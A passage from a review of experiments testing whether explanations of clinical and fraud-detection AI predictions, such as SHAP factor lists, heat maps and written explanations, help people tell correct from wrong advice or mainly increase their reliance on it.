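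The German interviews recorded only the misreadings that participants happened to mention, so the count is a minimum. Six people read the rows of the counterfactual table as measurements taken over time, and the interviewers noticed because participants said so. A doctor who misread a SHAP bar as the effect of treatment without saying so would probably have been counted among those who found the chart clear.

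Other features of these studies probably made the explanations look better than they would on a ward. Many participants were recruited through professional contacts or invitations, which people interested in AI are more likely to accept. Several studies explained the display to participants first. Most also gave participants little chance to notice a wrong prediction, because the researchers had chosen cases with correct alerts or checked that the patients seemed realistic and high-risk.

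The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want and which displays they would be willing to use, but poor evidence that a display is safe, because clinicians who feel they understand a display may trust it more even when they have misunderstood it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. Röber and colleagues warn that simple charts of factors can give a false sense of understanding, especially when they confirm what the reader expected.

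The researchers could have tested for this in most of the interviews by adding only a few minutes. They could have pointed to the haemoglobin bar and asked whether raising the patient's haemoglobin would lower the model's estimate, with "the chart does not show this" as a possible answer.

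## Experiments on treatment and risk decisions with ranked factors

Researchers can study decisions as well as opinions by having clinicians make a decision, see a model's advice, and decide again. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) did this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The experiment used six written cases. The advice showed the model's result alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation.

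The researchers measured acceptance by how far clinicians moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Average | Result only | Result + SHAP | Result + SHAP + clinical explanation |
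|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust (questionnaire total) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (questionnaire total) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine separate averages for faculty, fellows and residents. Faculty members, the most senior group, changed the most, with weights of 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. Clinicians in surgical departments changed little (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58), and the differences were not significant. No version offered the clinical explanation without SHAP, so we can't tell whether the SHAP scores contributed anything once clinicians had an explanation in medical language.

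However, none of these four outcomes measures whether clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. The study's abstract reports no accuracy result and mentions no deliberately wrong recommendations. Suppose the surgeon's first plan of two units was correct and the recommendation of four was a mistake. With a weight of 0.5, the surgeon orders one unit too many, and with a weight of 0.7, the excess is 1.4 units. The more persuasive display would do more harm and still get the better acceptance score.

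### Why an experiment needs wrong advice

A study that tested two charts on the same group of doctors might find that one helps them spot the model's errors, while the other only makes the model more convincing.

| | No chart | Chart A | Chart B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow correct advice | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Doctors follow wrong advice | 50% | 30% | 65% |

An experiment that used only correct advice would produce only the first row, and the charts would look equally good. Researchers need the second row to distinguish appropriate reliance from persuasion. They also need the "no chart" column to separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the advice.

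For *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Each participant diagnosed four patients from a throat photograph and a list of symptoms, using the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. They then diagnosed four other patients using a mock AI that labelled each case positive or negative. One randomly chosen group also saw bars showing how four signs, such as pus and redness, counted for or against strep. The other groups saw the AI's accuracy figures or photographs of similar cases. No group saw the AI's answer by itself, and none of the AI's advice was wrong.

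Participants recognised only 10% of the strep infections with the checklist, compared with 60% with the AI and the bar chart. But the checklist gave even the infected patients only an 11–17% chance of having strep, so a clinician could reasonably have called them negative. The AI was right every time, so participants' accuracy was the same as their rate of agreement with it (63% in the group with the bar chart). Anything that made participants more willing to follow the AI, including an unfaithful chart, would have raised their accuracy.

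The experiment used only correct advice, so it could measure only under-reliance, which was common. Participants with the bars rejected correct advice in 37% of cases. They also wanted a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients who did not have strep, compared with 30% when they used the checklist. The bars had the lowest agreement of the three AI displays, but only the difference from the similar photographs (76% agreement) was statistically significant. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of using only correct advice and recommend that future studies include AI errors.

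### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) included both kinds of advice in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and a participant's score for each patient was the rating of the drug they picked.

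Each participant made five choices without advice and twelve with it. Eight of the twelve recommendations were for a drug the experts considered best, and four were for a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves, without using a real model. They presented each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a general view of how accurate the advice was.

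Each recommendation came with no explanation, a placebo sentence saying that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. Without any advice, the average score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
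|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of four factors | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores overall, and scores were lowest when the advice came with a list of factors. The main reason for showing such a list is to protect clinicians from the model's mistakes, and it did not do that. It is less clear whether the list lowered scores further. The significant difference is between wrong advice with the list (0.262) and no advice (0.357), but wrong advice without an explanation already lowered the score to 0.298. The remaining drop of 0.036 could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two wrong-advice scores (0.214–0.310 and 0.250–0.345) mostly overlap.

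Participants gave no sign of noticing the problem. They rated the helpfulness of wrong advice shown with the list at 3.48 out of 5, about the same as correct advice without an explanation (3.45). Their confidence in their choices was 3.67 out of 5 both with wrong advice and the list and without any advice.

Clinicians also ignored much good advice. Following every recommendation would have produced an average score of 0.667, but participants who had advice averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet more familiar participants tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

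The experiment probably understates how much a wrong recommendation could mislead someone. Participants always saw a list of five drugs, and in the wrong-advice cases only the top one was a poor choice, so a doctor who distrusted it could pick a reasonable alternative from the list. Participants also could not learn over time how a model tends to behave, as they might at work.

### Stated usefulness and actual influence in sepsis treatment

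Two experiments used versions of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, so these experiments can show whether an explanation changed a prescription, but not whether the explanation made the prescription better.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribe for 16 patients, the first four as practice. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw the medical data alone, or with the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses and the five top-ranked features. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could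 compare their prescriptions for that patient.

The AI's recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the medical data. When the list of features was added, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the list. Doctors also spent about as long on each case with the list (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

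The doctors also gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, with trainees averaging 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the list of features had so little effect because the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or because the list may have been too basic. Some participants commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

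Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found the opposite attitude but a similar lack of effect on decisions. They had 24 US intensive-care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients. One patient came with no AI advice, one with a written recommendation, one with the recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with the recommendation and a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

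On a 7-point scale, participants rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence when they had the SHAP chart than when they had only the written recommendation. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they had no advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the gap between 42% and 33% is about two decisions, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the chart. The displays also always appeared in the same order, so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from participants getting used to the tool.

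Counting agreement also misses some of what participants did. Half accepted only part of a recommendation, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor, or the drug but at a later time. Seven others made every decision without any apparent influence from the AI. The reliance table in the first section doesn't include partial acceptance, which is probably common when a decision involves several drugs and doses.

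The explanations in both experiments also failed to explain the recommended treatment. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a patient belonged to a given group, and their SHAP chart explained that model. Nagendran and colleagues ranked features by how close the patient's values were to the group's average. Both displays addressed why the patient was in the group, but neither could show why patients in that group should get fluids instead of vasopressors.

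One clinician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart listed this factor but did not explain why it mattered. Unlike many readers in the comprehension tests, the clinician noticed that the explanation was missing, and rejected the recommendation. That may have been sensible, but the omission was a limitation of the display, not evidence that the recommended treatment was wrong.

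Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how raising the patient's legs affects their circulation. One would seek this information specifically when the AI disagreed with their own plan.

Other studies have produced mixed results on whether explanations influence clinicians. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding the contributing features to a model's score did not significantly change healthcare professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that advice influenced healthcare providers more when it came with an explanation. The blood-product experiment had a similar result, at least for explanations in clinical language. Whether a list of factors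 persuades clinicians may therefore depend on the task and the wording.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to wrong AI advice under more realistic conditions. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a paper chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressors, then saw a fictitious AI's recommendation and could change the doses. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

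The screen showed four explanations at once, including the five most important features. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. These doctors could clearly tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped.

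Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations may not have helped much. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the individual explanations did not correlate with how often they looked at them.

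The unsafe doses were extreme by design, so an experienced doctor could reject them without knowing how the AI had reached them. An error is harder to spot when a model uses a falsely high potassium reading, because its estimate may be reasonable for the recorded value. Explanations are most likely to help with errors of this kind, but success at catching extreme doses is only weak evidence that doctors would catch these subtler errors.

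### How little recent evidence there is

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 combine ranked factors with deliberately wrong advice, and fewer still compare advice accompanied by ranked factors with the same advice alone. Festor and colleagues included wrong advice but did not make this comparison. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* varied whether dermatologists received correct advice, but the advice was about photographs of skin lesions instead of lists of factors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* studied how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, but did not give them a detailed description of how the AI classified patients.

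In another project, some of the model's advice was wrong. Orlowska's thesis examines explanations for a model that decides whether COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. She reports that clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although it had classified only 50% of the cases correctly. If both percentages cover the same decisions, clinicians followed wrong advice in at least 36 of every 100, because at most 50 of the 86 predictions they followed could have been correct. SHAP was one of the three explanations they saw. But *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a paper from the same project, reports that there were ten clinicians, and there was no comparison group to show how often they would have followed the predictions without explanations.

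Reviews of the wider literature are consistent with these results. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical tools and describes them as typically small. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied influences on how well clinicians work with AI. Whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations and clinical expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation has been shown to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. For ranked factors in treatment decisions, even the claim that explanations change this weight looks too strong, since the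 factors made no measurable difference to the doses that Nagendran and colleagues' 86 doctors prescribed.

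## Experiments on diagnosis with heat maps

Unlike a list of factors, a heat map gives its reader a place in the image to check. If a model reports pneumonia and the software colours the lower left lung, a doctor can look for pneumonia there. If the colour falls on the shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction. Several research teams have tested whether heat maps help doctors catch more errors, and some of them included wrong predictions and compared heat maps with showing the prediction alone.

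### A biased model and the maps that could have exposed it

Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) was the cause.

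Clinicians judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps for the predictions. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when unaided.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
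|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Heat maps are meant to expose a model's flawed reasoning, and the biased model's maps did highlight regions that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw these maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the biased predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The maps may therefore have prevented much of the harm or none of it. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy.

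The researchers suggested that limited knowledge of AI was one reason, since many participants had not known that a model can be systematically biased. A doctor who doesn't expect such bias could mistake an oddly placed patch of colour for a software quirk, or assume that the model had found something people miss. The managers in Passi and Jackson's fieldwork heard the same excuse for factors that looked wrong.

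### What a map adds to the prediction

Neurosurgeons gained little from heat maps even when nobody was trying to mislead them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad removes speckle by averaging gradient maps over many slightly altered copies of the image. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and the map.

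The gain in the last step was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875. The surgeons changed some decisions because of the maps, and 31% of those changes were wrong. If each change turned a wrong reading into a right one or the reverse, a net gain of 7 implies only about 18 changes in all, so the maps seem not to have changed most decisions.

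Other studies in the review also found no benefit from heat maps. Sixteen orthopaedists became no more accurate when researchers added colour-coded maps to an AI's predictions. Twenty-eight clinicians who assessed possible breast cancers did worse with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the AI's advice. In the largest experiment of its kind that Ud Din and colleagues found, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without accompanying numbers. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so the result cannot be due to technical faults in Grad-CAM or a similar method.

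Evidence from working hospitals is scarce and mixed. In one study, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19, with Grad-CAM maps, while treating patients, but did not change their diagnoses. Researchers reported a significant improvement in another deployment across three centres, which also used Grad-CAM. Neither result reveals much about the maps themselves, because physicians in the first study could have ignored the AI's prediction, and those in the second could have benefited from the prediction alone.

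Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of the heat map from that of the prediction by showing the map first. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of the arm and hand were abnormal. Participants answered first unaided, then after seeing a Grad-CAM map, and finally after learning the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Overall accuracy was 52.2% unaided, 52.8% after the map and 60.6% after the diagnosis.

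On the X-rays that showed an abnormality, the map reduced participants' accuracy from about 66% to 58%. Accuracy then rose to 72% once they knew the diagnosis. A map without a diagnosis is hard to interpret because a coloured area could have counted towards either answer. Most participants also used a phone or a home computer, and each assessed only three examinations, so the study is better evidence of how confusing an unlabelled map can be than of how radiographers perform at work.

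Explanations helped specialists in at least one experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations accompanied them, a significant difference. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As the title indicates, the researchers designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's, so the gain may not carry over to an ordinary heat map.

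In a review of studies on explanations of all kinds, Ud Din and colleagues found much better results for clinicians' opinions than for safety. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid following wrong predictions. Two of those reported a benefit, and both used displays designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians, too few to detect a small effect in either direction.

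### Heat maps and written explanations

Developers can now attach a written explanation to a prediction as easily as a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) tested both kinds of explanation on 623 people with no medical background. Each person looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

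The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map made little difference. With it, the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong were each larger by less than one point. The text had the largest effect in both directions, and its extra harm compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant. The text persuaded people without making them better at judging whether the AI was right.

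Text ranks first in the last column because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by 3.0 points with the prediction alone and by 3.9 with text. All four displays would stop helping when the model's accuracy dropped to between 61% and 63%. These figures are rough, because people might well trust such a poor model less. Still, a hospital could not assume that the display with the best average in one trial would also be best with a weaker model.

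Most of the wrong explanations had some basis. In one case, the AI had called a harmless but irregular mole melanoma, and the explanation was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but a person without training cannot tell how much is too much. When the AI was right, people who read explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still did 11.7 points better than people who saw poor heat maps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might be less persuasive.

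*Nature Medicine* published the final version of the research in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives that version's figures for text, which are the same: a 13.4-point gain when the AI was right and a 21.1-point loss when it was wrong.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found a similar tendency to trust text explanations too much among 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with text and 20 with both.

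Across all cases, no display was significantly better than another. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They still preferred text. They ranked heat maps last, below no explanation, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its staff which display to use would probably have chosen text, which made them most likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

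Kayser and colleagues also examined the effect of wrong explanations. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was correct. Because a poor explanation can reveal that a finding is wrong, a wrong finding is more dangerous when its explanation is good. For instance, a map might mark a real shadow on the lung to which the AI gives the wrong name. Accuracy with heat maps fell by 4.9 points when the quality of the map did not match the correctness of the finding.

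When they did match, participants who had both a map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, and 4.5 points more accurate than those with the map alone. The map alone therefore added only about 1.8 points, even in the cases where it should have helped most. This is close to the 2.3-point difference between the two groups with the biased model. The participants here also had more encouragement to use the explanations, since they rated how useful each one was for judging the AI, and the researchers doubled the pay of the top fifth.

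A good-looking map, like a list of familiar factors, helps users judge whether a prediction is right only if right predictions have one much more often than wrong predictions do. Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose cases with an even spread of explanation quality, so their results cannot show how often good maps accompany right predictions in practice. A hospital could measure this for its own model by having radiologists rate a sample of maps without knowing which predictions were right.

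### Whether medical expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for six years on average. The physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department (Columbia DBMI), the lead author explains that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

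The respiratory-failure experiment is hard to reconcile with this account. Its participants were clinicians who treat hospital patients, yet their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they were shown a biased model's predictions.

One likely reason for the clash is that the physicians in the skin experiment had little accuracy to lose. Their unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also held for the images the AI got wrong, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, while lay people lost 21 points with text. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing their score. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment started at 73%, so their accuracy had much further to fall.

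The samples are also small. About 38 physicians used each display, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so there were fewer than a hundred cases per display in which a physician could have been misled. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, physicians would have been right on their own in only about 11 of those cases.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes the comparison fairer than the one with lay people. They called a participant "deferential" if the AI was also right about every image the participant got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

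However, this measure counts people as deferential if they cannot diagnose any of the images that the AI gets wrong, even if they never follow the AI. We would therefore expect deferential lay people to have lower accuracy before seeing any advice, and they did (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). The result for students may mean that they gave in to the AI more easily, or only that they knew less dermatology. In either case, more of the physicians reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but teaching students to be sceptical would help only if the first explanation is correct.

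Written explanations did not have the same effect on physicians as on lay people. Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with text and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages support this, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant in the preprint, which gives a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. DHInsights reports the same gains from the journal version and also describes the difference as not significant.

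Text did help the physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or ask a dermatologist, so this could be useful even without a gain in accuracy. But nobody in the experiment could order a test, so the benefit to patients is unknown.

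Rainey and colleagues' results also offer some support for the idea that experience protects radiographers from being misled by AI. Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of the heat maps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points after they had seen all of its feedback, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3. The overall difference in accuracy between the two groups was not significant.

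Specialists can be misled too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category to create plausible errors. The ratings used a scale like the one radiologists use to grade breast images for suspicion of cancer. According to the headline, the AI misled the radiologists and could make the error more persuasive. Doctors on the simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe doses, but they could recognise those errors without help from an explanation.

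The source of the errors may matter as much as their size. Xu and colleagues' AI made natural mistakes and tended to do poorly on atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the photograph, which people sometimes handled better. Such images may also look unusual to a doctor and put the doctor on guard. But a model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia can be wrong about a patient whose X-ray looks ordinary. Expertise should therefore protect better against errors on unusual-looking images than against errors on ordinary-looking ones.

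Averages for a whole profession also hide large differences between its members. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' readings and worsened others'. Results varied in much the same way among the dermatologists who saw explanations. A hospital can't tell which of its staff a heat map would help just from knowing that they are experienced.

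### When ignoring the AI does more damage

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict most of the evidence so far. In the study, 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Some were radiologists, and the others were doctors from other fields or trainees. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with both the prediction and annotations on the scan.

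Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. They tended to reject correct advice when they felt uncertain. The annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the journal version, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study included 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. When correct advice came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would get 80% of the scans right alone would get about 88% right with this help. The figure covers only correct advice and does not compare annotated advice with the AI's prediction alone, so it does not measure what the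 annotations added.

Ignoring the AI caused more mistakes than following it largely because most of its advice was correct. It gave correct advice on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong advice on 10. A reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would make four mistakes by ignoring the AI and three by following it, even though wrong advice would be three times as likely as correct advice to lead to a mistake. If the AI had been wrong about half the scans, the same reader would have made two or three mistakes by ignoring it and seven or eight by following it. In the respiratory-failure experiment, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model.

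Doctors may therefore have behaved the same way in both experiments. At a hospital with an accurate model, more patients may die because doctors ignore correct warnings than because they follow false ones. In that case, a display that makes doctors follow the model more often will help on average. The same display would do harm if the model became less accurate, for example after the hospital bought a new scanner, and the staff might have no way to tell.

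The annotations were also easier to check. A mark on a CT scan shows where blood should be visible, and an experienced reader can usually see whether it is. A coloured patch over a cloudy area of the lungs does not show whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure, because both can cause clouding. But checking takes time. Readers were no faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, and in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the time per X-ray rose from 36 seconds with no explanation to 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with a heat map and text.

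*Calibrating Reliance* also found that under-reliance was more common and more harmful than over-reliance. Its simulations involved over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, heart traces and endoscopy. AI advice improved average accuracy by only 2 points, and participants relied on it appropriately less than half the time. All of them chose their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

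### Whether the doctor or the model should go first

Xu and colleagues tested whether seeing the AI's advice before or after making a diagnosis affects accuracy. In half of the conditions, participants diagnosed each image alone before they saw the advice. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

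The order seemed to affect how people reached that accuracy. When the AI's advice came first, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, although this was not significant after adjustment for other differences between participants. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. Xu and colleagues also report that when the advice came first, both lay people and physicians did worse on the images the AI got wrong. If overall accuracy was the same, they must have done somewhat better on the images it got right.

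Xu and colleagues and Zewe's article both favour having users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This gives doctors a chance to notice when they disagree with the AI, which they cannot do if its answer has already shaped their own. But Fitton, in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reposted the abstract of a review that found clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they decided first. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones.

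Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to change it, whether the AI is right or wrong. Deciding first should therefore suit experienced doctors who work with a model that often makes mistakes. But it could harm patients when the model is better than the doctor. The primary care physicians, for example, were right 11.5% of the time on their own and would have done far better by copying the AI.

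## Evidence from lending, fraud review, child welfare and staff scheduling

Fraud review suits experiments on explanations because researchers can score every decision. An online shop that accepts a stolen card learns of the fraud when the card's owner disputes the charge. Doctors who choose a dose for sepsis never find out so clearly whether they chose well.

### Two fraud-review experiments with the same analysts

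In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three professional fraud analysts and a model that an online retailer was already using. The model automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and people review those in between. The analysts judged samples of these uncertain payments in three stages. They first saw only the payment details, then also the model's risk score, and finally also the six factors that counted most toward the score. The factors came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

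A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but with payments the analysts had not seen (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022).

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per payment | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per payment | 2022: revenue lost |
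|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| … with random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| … with irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

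In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but this gain was never firmly established. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as statistically significant, while Jesus and colleagues, who ran the study, report that the difference between explanations and the score alone was not significant.

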